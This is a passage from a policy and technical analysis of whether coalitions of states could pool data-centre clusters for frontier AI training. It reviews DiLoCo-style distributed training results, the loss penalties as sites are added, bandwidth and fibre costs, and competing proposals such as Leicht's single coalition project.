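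Spreading a run also makes its demand for power more flexible. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if they agreed to slow their chips for about 22 hours a year. If one campus held the whole run, all of it would slow during those hours. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, which doesn't wait for slow sites, one site could cut its power while the others kept running at full speed.

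Andersson Lipcsey and Negele make a much weaker claim about compute. Pooling adds no chips, and at the start of 2026 the United States had more than ten times as many in operation as Europe. But each of Europe's clusters is too small for a frontier-scale run, so without pooling their chips can't contribute to one. Pooling therefore makes a big difference to a state whose cluster would otherwise be useless for such a run, even if it doesn't reduce the American lead.

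More surprisingly, they argue that using many sites helps politically, even though it would seem to mean more governments to satisfy. The project could offer jobs and investment to many host countries instead of one, and they say countries outside the EU could join more easily. It could build on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already runs Europe's network of supercomputers. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reported in October that Canada had decided to join that network, which supports their point about countries outside the EU.

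The blueprint is probably too optimistic about how well its members will cooperate. Brookings describes European governments competing over who will host the computing power, whose company will lead, who will pay and whose data everyone will share. Splitting the computing power across several sites would settle only the first dispute. Funding has also been slow. The blueprint assumes that Europe will have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but the European Commission did not open the tender for them until 30 July 2026.

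Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's recommendations are modest and would be useful even if no pooled run ever took place. They want EU bodies to:

- survey spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, and make it easier to connect AI sites to the main fibre routes
- publish a reference guide to European AI infrastructure, and have the EU's AI Office follow progress in distributed training
- speed up permits and grid connections, align the rules between countries and approve a set of candidate sites in advance
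- clarify how data protection and sovereignty rules apply when training data crosses borders within the EU.

### Chips matter more than distance

One can accept all of this engineering and still doubt the conclusion. Epoch AI's example of a ten-gigawatt run uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites synchronize after every step, so model quality doesn't suffer. Linking them would require 4,800 kilometres of fibre and cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

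By that calculation, distance looks like a minor expense, at least for a buyer who can afford ten gigawatts of chips. Google DeepMind has since described Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use idle chips wherever they are, over ordinary internet-scale connections. If distance isn't what keeps middle powers from the frontier, making it easier to train across distant clusters may not help them much.

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power, but not how much they need. Any improvement that helps small clusters work together is also available to the companies with the largest ones, and those companies will adopt it quickly if it is worth having. Google itself developed much of the DiLoCo family. The leading companies also have other advantages that networking methods don't affect, such as very fast memory, which can make up nearly half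 the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect dominance in compute to remain an advantage, for countries as well as companies, and export controls on chips to remain effective.

Suppose a coalition pools its clusters without any loss and has a tenth of the leading developer's computing power. In an article on training over the internet, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both the coalition and the leader grew at that pace, the coalition would reach the leader's present level in about 17 months, but the leader would still have ten times as much computing power. Better networking could keep the coalition from being even further behind, but only more chips, or much better use of them, would close the gap.

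Epoch AI and Kryś and colleagues weren't writing mainly about states, and some of their conclusions don't apply to states. Epoch AI's forecast that internet training will stay behind the frontier this decade concerns projects that have to attract other people's spare chips. There is no shortage of chips worldwide. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and even the largest sites each held less than 2% of them. Volunteer projects can get only a small part of that stock, whereas governments can borrow money and buy chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that distributed training could help countries cooperate, because each can keep its data within its own borders.

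On this view, states should buy computing capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager has proposed that Europe should have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share at about 5% in 2025, so Europe would have to triple its share while the world total is growing fast.

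Abecassis and colleagues, who support pooling, respond that DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, came close to the leading models while spending much less. They add that a coalition could bet on research that depends less on scale. Leicht thinks the comparison with DeepSeek and Mistral misleads governments, because the few million dollars often quoted for a Chinese model cover only its final training run. A developer also needs chips for thousands of experiments, for later stages of training and for the AI agents that now do much of its programming. Leicht accepts that new research directions might pay off, but thinks a company with more chips and researchers would probably find any breakthrough first.

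### One project, perhaps in one place

If chips are scarce, a coalition has none to spare for the complications of training across several sites. Epoch AI's reasons why companies prefer a single campus apply at least as strongly to states, which also have to negotiate with each other. If the next advance in training needs constant communication, a coalition that has built its clusters in eight countries won't be able to move them together.

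Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, but to spread their clusters out once they need more than ten gigawatts. Europe's position is unclear. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think that no single European site has enough power for the largest runs. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief from the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, lists a campus near Paris that is meant to reach one gigawatt by 2028, with Mistral as its main customer. Sieker warns that many of the listed projects are still only announcements.

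Sieker's own argument is that the EU's gigafactories are supposed to train frontier models but have few potential customers for this, because almost nobody in Europe is in a position to train one. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each. Five companies accounted for 25 of them, and Mistral, the only European developer on the list, for two. Sieker therefore recommends that most gigafactories serve many smaller clients. The brief also notes that pre-training usually takes place on one site, while reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, can be spread over several. It doesn't argue for concentration, but it exposes a gap in the case for pooling, since linking five clusters won't produce a team that knows how to train a frontier model on them.

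Leicht proposes creating that team as a single organisation, built like a private AI company and funded by a coalition of perhaps the EU, Canada and Australia. It would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centers to house them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $65 billion would pay for about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 engineers, many of them hired away from American companies. Some $80 billion would go on maintaining support among voters and host regions, for instance through cheaper electricity. Each government would appoint a senior politician to deal with the project, but these politicians would have no say in technical work. Leicht admits that the numbers could be far off.

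Leicht rejects cheaper versions, arguing that a second-rate model won't protect anyone if the United States withholds its best models, and that otherwise middle powers would do better to import those models and spend their money on using them well. This argument doesn't cover a temporary cut-off like the one in June, when a model a few months behind the frontier might have kept many services running until access returned. Leicht accepts that such a model has uses, including secure access and training on sensitive data, but doesn't think they justify a project on this scale. Abecassis and colleagues expect even a partnership that never takes the lead to bring benefits, such as bargaining power and a stronger AI industry at home.

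Leicht's plan would centralize money, staff and command, but spread the data centers across several countries and put the offices in different cities. It would choose some countries because they can build quickly, others because they have plenty of power, and a few because their finance ministries want the investment at home. Its largest training runs would still need either one site big enough to hold them or a way to train across several, so the plan might depend on the same methods as a pooled run. Existing sovereign clusters have only a minor role. The project would take over government supercomputers from their present users until the new data centers opened.

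Both a pooled run and a single project would depend on American chips. Leicht expects Washington to consider withholding them, or to tempt individual members away with investment and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, members would commit most of their contribution in a form they couldn't take back. The coalition would also threaten to withhold goods that the American chip industry needs, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips. Brookings advises against such threats because they would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

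Leicht writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen." Governments have so far agreed to something much smaller. European countries plan to open a joint laboratory for frontier models in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Leicht's project would cost hundreds of times as much.

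### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about whether second place is worth paying for, which no experiment will settle. The rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

The first question is how much model quality a pooled run loses when its sites synchronize only occasionally. If the loss grows quickly with the number of sites, a coalition would do better to link three large clusters than fifteen small ones, and some members could contribute little except money.

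Bandwidth determines how much of that loss a coalition has to accept. Neighbouring states could lease or lay enough fibre to synchronize often, but a coalition that includes Canada and Australia would have to send its updates through undersea cables.

People who expect pooled clusters to stay behind the frontier are most concerned with total compute. Even a perfect network can't make up for having too few chips for a frontier-scale training run, and the amount of compute required keeps rising while governments plan and build.

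Finally, if several governments can't run a training job together as reliably as one company can, the case for a single project under one management would still hold, even if pooling did well on quality, bandwidth and compute.

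## Whether the model gets worse as sites are added

A fair test uses the same model, amount of text and total compute for both training methods, and changes only how often the copies merge. Researchers usually do this by splitting one large batch evenly among the copies, so any difference in the finished models comes from the training method.

### A warning from 2024

Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, was among the first to repeat Google's DiLoCo experiments. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas that merged every 500 steps. They measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones. After 88,000 steps, perplexity was nearly the same with DiLoCo (13.73) as with ordinary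 data parallelism (13.68).

But DiLoCo matched data parallelism only at the very end of the run. In a run half as long, eight replicas would have produced a clearly worse model than data parallelism, and four replicas would have used the compute better.

The gap was wider for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and four replicas. Data parallelism reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when it merged every 125 steps and 11.14 when it merged every 500. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that 500 steps was too long here because the batches were four times as large, so the replicas processed four times as much text between merges. Their cross-border run, on rented machines in Canada, Finland and two American states, used the 500-step version, which lost the most quality. They thought two or four replicas were ready for practical use, but eight did not yet match data parallelism in shorter runs.

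### The scaling laws

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments at Google, reported in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight replicas that merged every 30 steps. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of compute. For every combination, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They used the trends in these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

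The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary data parallelism. The last column converts the eight-replica gap into compute using the method explained below.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Extra compute needed with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2× |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6× |
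| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4× |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3× |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25× |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |

More replicas mean a higher loss at nearly every size, and up to 2.4 billion parameters the penalty shrinks as the model grows.

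The single replica in the first column has nothing to merge with, but it still beats ordinary training because the outer momentum step helps by itself. A company with one big campus can also use that step, so one-replica DiLoCo is the better baseline for a coalition. Four replicas at 10 billion parameters are 0.5% behind that baseline, compared with 0.3% behind ordinary training.

Nobody has firmly established why the penalty shrinks. One reason may be that larger models train for longer. They get more text, and their best batch size grows more slowly than the amount of text, so they take more steps and merge more times. This would fit the late catch-up in OpenDiLoCo. However, when Charles and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, the curves for one, two and four replicas stayed roughly parallel, so more training alone did not close the gap. They also found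 that larger models lose less from a longer interval between merges. This suggests that large models are harmed less when their replicas drift apart, but it doesn't explain why.

It is tempting to conclude that the penalty disappears at frontier size. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve to each column, with N as the number of parameters:

data parallelism: loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

eight replicas: loss ≈ 21.051 × N^(−0.1018)

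The eight-replica curve starts higher but falls faster, and the two cross at roughly 10 billion parameters. The researchers did no eight-replica run of that size to test this. The four-replica curve crosses at about 4 billion, but runs at that size and above don't bear out the prediction. Four replicas were 0.26% behind at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion, so the penalty had stopped shrinking. This may only reflect the settings, which the researchers predicted for the two largest models instead of tuning, and differences this small could be noise. But the curves are accurate only to within a few percent, which is too imprecise to predict such small gaps.

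The table compares each method at its own best batch size, which understates how well DiLoCo performs against data parallelism at larger batches. Developers of large models prefer large batches because more chips can then work at once and the run finishes sooner. As the batch grows past its best size, models trained with data parallelism quickly get worse, while those trained with DiLoCo get only slightly worse. With large enough batches, DiLoCo with two, four and eventually eight replicas beats data parallelism.

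### How one percent of loss becomes a quarter of the compute

A loss gap of 1% sounds negligible. It isn't, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and 20N tokens needs about 120 × N² FLOP. If compute grows with the square of N, the data-parallel curve above becomes

loss ∝ compute^(−0.0477)

Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3%. To close a gap between two losses, compute must grow by a factor equal to their ratio raised to the 21st power, since 1 / 0.0477 ≈ 21. Closing a 1% gap takes 1.01²¹, or about 1.23, times the compute. Closing the 1.1% gap for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters takes about 1.25 times.

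Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that going from one node to eight is like dividing compute by 1.5. That factor corresponds to a loss gap of about 2%, the gap seen in the mid-sized models. For the largest model tested with eight replicas, the factor would be 1.25 compared with data parallelism, or 1.35 compared with one-replica DiLoCo. So 1.5 looks slightly too high for larger models, if the trend holds.

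This conversion may understate the compute needed to close the gap, though. Its formula lets the loss fall towards zero, but the real loss must level off above zero because text is never fully predictable. Charles and colleagues found that the formulas that best predicted their 2.4-billion-parameter results included such a floor. Closing the same percentage gap takes far more compute near the floor.

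Epoch AI also extends its estimate to 10,000 nodes and gets a sixfold penalty. This assumes that every doubling of the number of sites costs the same, about 14% more compute. A coalition of states would have far fewer sites, and for them the rule gives the following rough figures:

- Three sites would need about 1.24 times the compute of one, and fifteen about 1.7 times. The same chips would be worth nearly 1.4 times as much in three clusters as in fifteen.
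- A fifth site would have to add at least 4.5% to the coalition's total compute to be worth including as a full replica, and a ninth at least 2.3%.

A country with a mid-sized cluster could easily join as a separate replica without making the model worse. If a country with only a few hundred chips joined a run of a hundred thousand this way, the model would get slightly worse.

### Other teams, and more than eight sites

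Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, working outside Google, have since found nearly the same penalties with a different body of text and a different model design (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher than data parallelism's at 178 million parameters and 1.6% higher at 512 million. Charles and colleagues found 2.3% and 1.7% at similar sizes. Such close agreement between separate teams makes the basic pattern hard to dispute, at least for small models.

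Horoi and colleagues then went up to 128 workers, where the penalty grew much faster than Epoch AI's rule predicts. The smaller model's loss was 16.5% higher than with data parallelism. By the conversion above, that is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of more than 20, compared with the rule's prediction of about 2.6. But the total batch was fixed at 524,000 tokens, so each worker trained on only two short passages of text per step. National clusters would have far larger batches, so the result is a better guide to networks of hobbyists than to a dozen governments training a model together.

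A better way of merging the workers' updates removes part of the penalty. IsoLoCo, which evens out the averaged update across its directions, cut the penalty at 128 workers from 16.5% to 9.7%. With 16 workers and 512 million parameters, it beat ordinary data parallelism by 0.2%. Part of this gain comes from a better optimizer, as with one-replica DiLoCo, and IsoLoCo's loss was still 1.5% higher with 16 workers than with one.

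Its advantage also depends on frequent merging. When Horoi and colleagues lengthened the interval between merges from 30 steps to 240, with eight workers, its lead over DiLoCo fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. DiLoCo's own loss rose by 2%, nearly as much as it had when the number of workers rose from one to eight. A coalition on slow links would need long intervals, so both the intervals and the added sites would raise its loss. Most of the evidence on the number of sites, however, comes from intervals of about 30 steps.

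The best evidence on training larger models across many sites comes from Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, which replaces the inner optimizer AdamW with Muon. They tuned the method at five sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. The gap to data parallelism widened with more workers, as it does with DiLoCo, but more slowly, and with 16 workers it narrowed as training got bigger. A February 2026 revision reports that, for a 15-billion-parameter model, 16 workers nearly matched a single one. On benchmarks, the model matched ordinary training with AdamW. This is encouraging, but AdamW is the weaker optimizer, and a rival with one campus could also use Muon.

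Douillard and colleagues had seen a similar trend with Streaming DiLoCo. Small models merged every 100 steps were slightly worse than those trained with data parallelism, but the merged models' loss improved faster as model size increased. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues reported less favourable results. Data parallelism outperformed every low-communication method they tried on models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and all the methods got slightly worse when the number of workers rose from 8 to 16.

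Some newer designs never merge all the sites' models at once. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026), each worker exchanges its model with only one or two randomly chosen others. With 30 steps between exchanges, the model's quality was close to DiLoCo's. A worker with a poor connection could take fewer steps so that the others didn't have to wait.

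Sani and colleagues (2024) claim that their system *Photon*, which trains language models by federated learning, converges faster than DiLoCo. If so, a run would need fewer steps to reach a given loss, which would help a coalition. But faster convergence does not establish how the final model compares with one trained at a single site, or how much worse the model gets with each site added.

### Google's tests with eight learners

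*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports better results. Google's researchers compared eight learners with ordinary data parallelism on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and benchmark scores matched at every size. The benchmarks cover common sense, reading and school science, plus questions about images and documents.

They found the same for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This was less predictable because such a model has to spread the work evenly among its "experts", and each learner can balance the work only for its own share of the text. The two models tested used 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token.

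The longest comparison used a model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, with and without simulated failures:

| Method | Simulated chips | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Eight learners | no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Data parallelism | 1.2 million | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Eight learners | 1.2 million | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

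Failures slowed training but hardly affected either method's scores. With 1.2 million chips, eight learners got about 1.5 times (88 / 58) as much useful work out of the same machines as the other method did. By coincidence, that gain would roughly cancel Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty.

A coalition shouldn't count on this, because the benefit depends on having an enormous number of unreliable chips. With 150,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 98% of the time and data parallelism 88%, a gain of only 1.1 times. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also assumed a high failure rate of one per chip per year. Failures in Meta's Llama 3 run averaged about one per chip every five and a half years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 210,000 of Google's simulated chips, and with that many simulated chips data parallelism did useful work more than 80% of the time.

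The test with two types of chip matters more for states, because their clusters will rarely contain the same hardware. Google put four learners on each type. The slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. The model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 26 billion tokens. It scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision when the syncer waited for all eight learners, 51.4 and 25.7 when it waited for only one, and 55.3 and 37.0 with the grace window, which also kept every machine busy. Mixed chips therefore did no clear damage as long as the syncer gave slower sites time to report. But both types came from the same company, and a mix of Nvidia, Google and Chinese chips would be a harder test.

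Acker and colleagues (2025), however, found that their version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism in pre-training and that later training stages didn't close the gap. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team cites this result as a reason to get pre-training right, since its own models held up after later training.

### Do the two results conflict?

Charles and colleagues measured a penalty in loss with eight replicas, while the Decoupled DiLoCo Team found no penalty in benchmark scores with eight learners. Benchmark scores are much less sensitive than loss, so they may not have been able to detect a penalty of the size Charles and colleagues measured.

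Google's own data allow a rough check. When Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with data parallelism on ten times as much text, the model's average text score rose from 55.1 to 61.8. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.5 is a bit less than a fifth of a factor of ten, so losing that much compute should lower the score by about 1.2 points. At the larger budgets, where scores rise more slowly, the drop should be about 0.7 points.

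The observed differences were of that order, but not all in the same direction. Eight learners were 0.7 points behind at 26 billion tokens, 0.3 ahead at 260 billion and 0.4 ahead at 1.3 trillion. Chance alone produces differences this big. When Google varied the number of learners, the text scores for 2, 4, 8 and 16 were 55.1, 55.9, 54.4 and 54.5, with no clear trend between 2 and 8. After further training, two models that differed only in whether Google had simulated failures scored 35.4 and 28.7 on a test of school mathematics.

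The results don't contradict each other, because a penalty of 1.25 to 1.5 times the compute could be present in Google's runs and still not show up in the benchmarks. "Parity" means only that any penalty was too small for the benchmarks to detect.

The real penalty may also be smaller for Decoupled DiLoCo than for the original method. At the two larger budgets, its models did better than expected from a 1.5-fold handicap. Decoupled DiLoCo also averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately. With 16 learners, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6, compared with plain averaging. The vision score with 16 learners was still 4 points lower than with 8, but the team expects larger models and more text to reduce that drop.

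For about eight well-run sites that merge often, it is reasonable to plan for losing between zero and a third of the compute. A loss of a third would matter, but much less than the United States' tenfold advantage in chips over Europe. If sites merge less often, or there are dozens of them, the evidence is weaker and the loss is probably larger.

### How far the tests are from frontier size

All these comparisons used very little compute by frontier standards. Charles and colleagues' 10-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Thérien and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10²², if they kept to 20 tokens per parameter, and Google's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²². Grok 4, from 2025, took about 17,000 times as much as Google's model.

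The gap in model size is smaller. Thérien and colleagues expect the largest compute-optimal models of the near future to have 2 to 15 trillion parameters, 130 to 1,000 times as many as the largest model they tested.

Larger distributed runs exist, and in late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest ones over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. But measuring any loss in quality from distributing the training requires a second model trained at one site with the same data and compute, and few developers will pay to train a large model twice.

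A coalition could afford a much better test than any yet published. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than five days on a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation. The coalition could train this model once on a single site and once across several, then compare the results. The comparison would be at 40 times the compute of Google's longest one, and would cost very little next to the clusters themselves.

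## How much bandwidth a pooled run needs

Merging less often can produce a worse model, so a coalition would want its sites to merge as often as their links allow. It could build links fast enough for the sites to synchronize after every step, as chips in one building do, or it could use ordinary links and send far less data over them. The links in the first plan would be several hundred thousand times faster than those in the second. Engineers measure link speeds in gigabits per second (Gbps, a billion bits per second), terabits per second (Tbps, 1,000 Gbps) and petabits per second (Pbps, 1 million Gbps).

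### A network fast enough for ordinary training

Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design is an example of what the fast network would take. It would have about 3.7 million Nvidia chips at 23 sites. In 100 days, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, use 4 trillion of them for each token, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

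The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller runs that batches of 1.1 billion tokens would still be useful with this much text. At that size, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step of a 100-day run lasts 4.8 seconds. If synchronizing may add at most 5% to each step, the sites have about a quarter of a second to average their gradients.

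They do this around a ring. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. The pieces go round once, picking up every site's values, and then continue round to deliver the totals. Half the traffic goes clockwise and half anticlockwise, so each link carries about one model's worth of data in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter that is

72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

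which takes 0.19 seconds at 6 Pbps. Light needs another 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometres of fibre, for a total of about 0.22 seconds.

On land, 6 Pbps is surprisingly cheap. One pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps, or about 51 Tbps, so 120 pairs are enough. Burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre at American prices, while the 120 pairs and their casing cost only $6,700 per kilometre. The whole route costs about $290 million, and switches at the sites add $120 million.

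Most of the money goes on digging, so a coalition would save little by building a slower network. At the same prices, 1,000 kilometres would cost about $60 million with 120 fibre pairs and $54 million with 12. Leasing existing fibre avoids the digging.

The $410 million total is probably too low, because Epoch AI's list of costs doesn't include the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbps per channel, each link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 for the ring. If they cost $5,000 apiece, which is a guess, they would add $1.7 billion. But Epoch AI puts the chips and buildings at about $240 billion, so the network would account for less than 1% of the combined cost.

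### What companies have built

The best-documented real case is NVIDIA's test with a 340-billion-parameter model split between Chicago and Ashburn. The chips at each site first combined their gradients, so the long link carried one combined gradient per site instead of one per replica. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing. Utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%. NVIDIA published the link's delay but not its bandwidth, so a coalition can't tell from this test how fast a link it would need.

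Google and OpenAI have disclosed even less about the multi-site runs behind Gemini and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings, possibly on a single campus. If so, that run would be a poor guide to training across clusters in different countries.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites are closer to what a coalition would need. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a dedicated fibre network connects them so that several sites can work on one training job, because no single location has enough land and power. In the same article, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that training now needs multiple data centres.

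The two sites are now among the largest anywhere. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimated in July 2026 that the Wisconsin site held 446,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gave 769,000 for Atlanta. The computing equipment at the two sites uses about a gigawatt in total.

Microsoft announced the linked "superfactory" in November 2025, but Microsoft (2026) says equipment at the first Wisconsin building came online only in April 2026 and the building was fully operational in June. A large run across both sites is therefore very unlikely to have started before spring 2026, and Microsoft's announcements don't name any model trained that way. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also stresses a less demanding use for the network, moving different kinds of work, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to whichever site has room.

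Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network carries up to 400 Tbps. That is a fifteenth of the speed in Epoch AI's design, but plenty for today's models. If all of that capacity were on one link, two sites could swap the 16-bit gradients of a 1-trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds, and those of a 100-trillion-parameter model in 4 seconds. Microsoft says it designed Fairwater for models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Training those would require long training steps, heavy overlap between communication and computation, or a faster network.

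By late 2026, equipment makers were selling such links under the name "scale-across". Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on them. Meta presented its own version in October (Sunkad and Baldonado 2026, *OCP Summit 2026*). Meta still uses very large clusters, and Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credit a gigawatt-scale one with making its new Muse models possible.

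Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centers 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. The service runs over 12 strands of dark fibre, fibre already in the ground that the tenant connects to its own equipment. With the channels Epoch AI assumes, 12 strands could carry about 300 Tbps each way. Neighbouring states with clusters near a border could probably buy such a link with existing technology.

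### Sending less

Now suppose the coalition has only ordinary links and trains a model with 1 trillion parameters. This size is realistic for public machines, since *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training at about this scale on shared European machines. In this example, the sites use DiLoCo with 4-bit outer gradients, take 10 seconds per step and merge every 100 steps.

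Each outer gradient is 4 trillion bits. Averaging around a ring of n sites makes each site send 2(n − 1)/n times that, because the pieces go around the ring once to be summed and again to distribute the totals. This factor is 1.6 for five sites and 1.75 for eight, and is always below 2. Rounding it up to 2 gives 8 trillion bits per site per synchronization, which takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbps and 800 seconds at 10 Gbps. The sites compute for 100 × 10 = 1,000 seconds between synchronizations, so either link is fast enough.

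The slowest link that keeps up is

bandwidth = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter / (H × seconds per step)

or 8 Gbps in this case. Ordinary data parallelism, with 16-bit gradients after every step, moves 32 trillion bits each time. At 100 Gbps this takes 320 seconds for every 10 seconds of computing. To finish within one step, each site would need 3.2 Tbps.

The table shows the share of time the chips would spend computing. "Waiting" means they stop during the exchange, and "overlapped" means they keep training, as in Streaming DiLoCo.

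| Link per site | DiLoCo exchange | Computing, waiting | Computing, overlapped | Data-parallel exchange | Computing, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gbps | 4,000 s | 20% | 25% | 16,000 s | under 0.1% |
| 10 Gbps | 800 s | 56% | 100% | 3,200 s | 0.3% |
| 100 Gbps | 80 s | 93% | 100% | 320 s | 3% |
| 800 Gbps | 10 s | 99% | 100% | 40 s | 20% |

At 10 Gbps, overlapping synchronization with training nearly doubles the useful work, but updates can be only about five steps stale, according to the Streaming DiLoCo paper. If the sites divide the model into 20 fragments and synchronize one every five steps, each fragment is 0.4 trillion bits and takes 40 seconds to send, which fits within the 50 seconds that five steps take. At 100 Gbps, even the simple method of pausing training to synchronize would be tolerable. INTELLECT-1 paused this way, training for about 38 minutes and then synchronizing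 for about 7, according to Epoch AI.

These figures are for an ideal case. They assume that:

- every site has the full speed of its link in both directions at once, with no other traffic
- the sites take equally long over their steps
- the averaged result travels at 4 bits too.

If the result went back at 16 bits, each site would move up to 20 trillion bits per merge and need 20 Gbps, so a 10 Gbps link would no longer be enough. If eight sites reported to one coordinator, each site would move 4 trillion bits each way, but the coordinator would move 32 trillion each way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* splits the syncer into as many parts as there are learners to avoid concentrating the load.

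The 10-second step is the assumption most likely to fail. If every parameter is active, a site needs about 32,000 H100s at 30% utilisation to process 16 million tokens in 10 seconds. But most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Epoch AI's design, that share is one in 18. At that ratio, the same site would finish a step in about 0.6 seconds, but the outer gradient would be just as large, so the site would need 144 Gbps. It could reduce this by using larger batches or merging less often, at some risk to quality.

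Larger models need more bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates how much more if a developer enlarges the model and the training text by a factor of n, and the cluster by n² so that training takes no longer. The useful batch size grows by only about n^0.3, so each step gets shorter by a factor of n^0.7 while the message gets n times larger, and the bandwidth needed grows by n^1.7. Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters would raise it fiftyfold, from 8 to 400 Gbps, unless the sites merged less often, which larger models tolerate better.

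A site that joins late, or returns after a long failure, needs a faster link than a site already taking part. It must first download the parameters and the two values AdamW stores for each one, which total 96 trillion bits for this model at 32 bits per number. Google's system requires the download to finish within one synchronization interval, here 1,000 seconds, so the site needs almost 100 Gbps. At 10 Gbps the download would take 2.7 hours.

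*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, reports a test in which four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout and four more joined for part of the run, with total compute held fixed. The extra learners cut training time by 25% with Decoupled DiLoCo. With data parallelism they increased it by 2%, because copying the model to them and synchronizing over greater distances took more time than their added compute saved.

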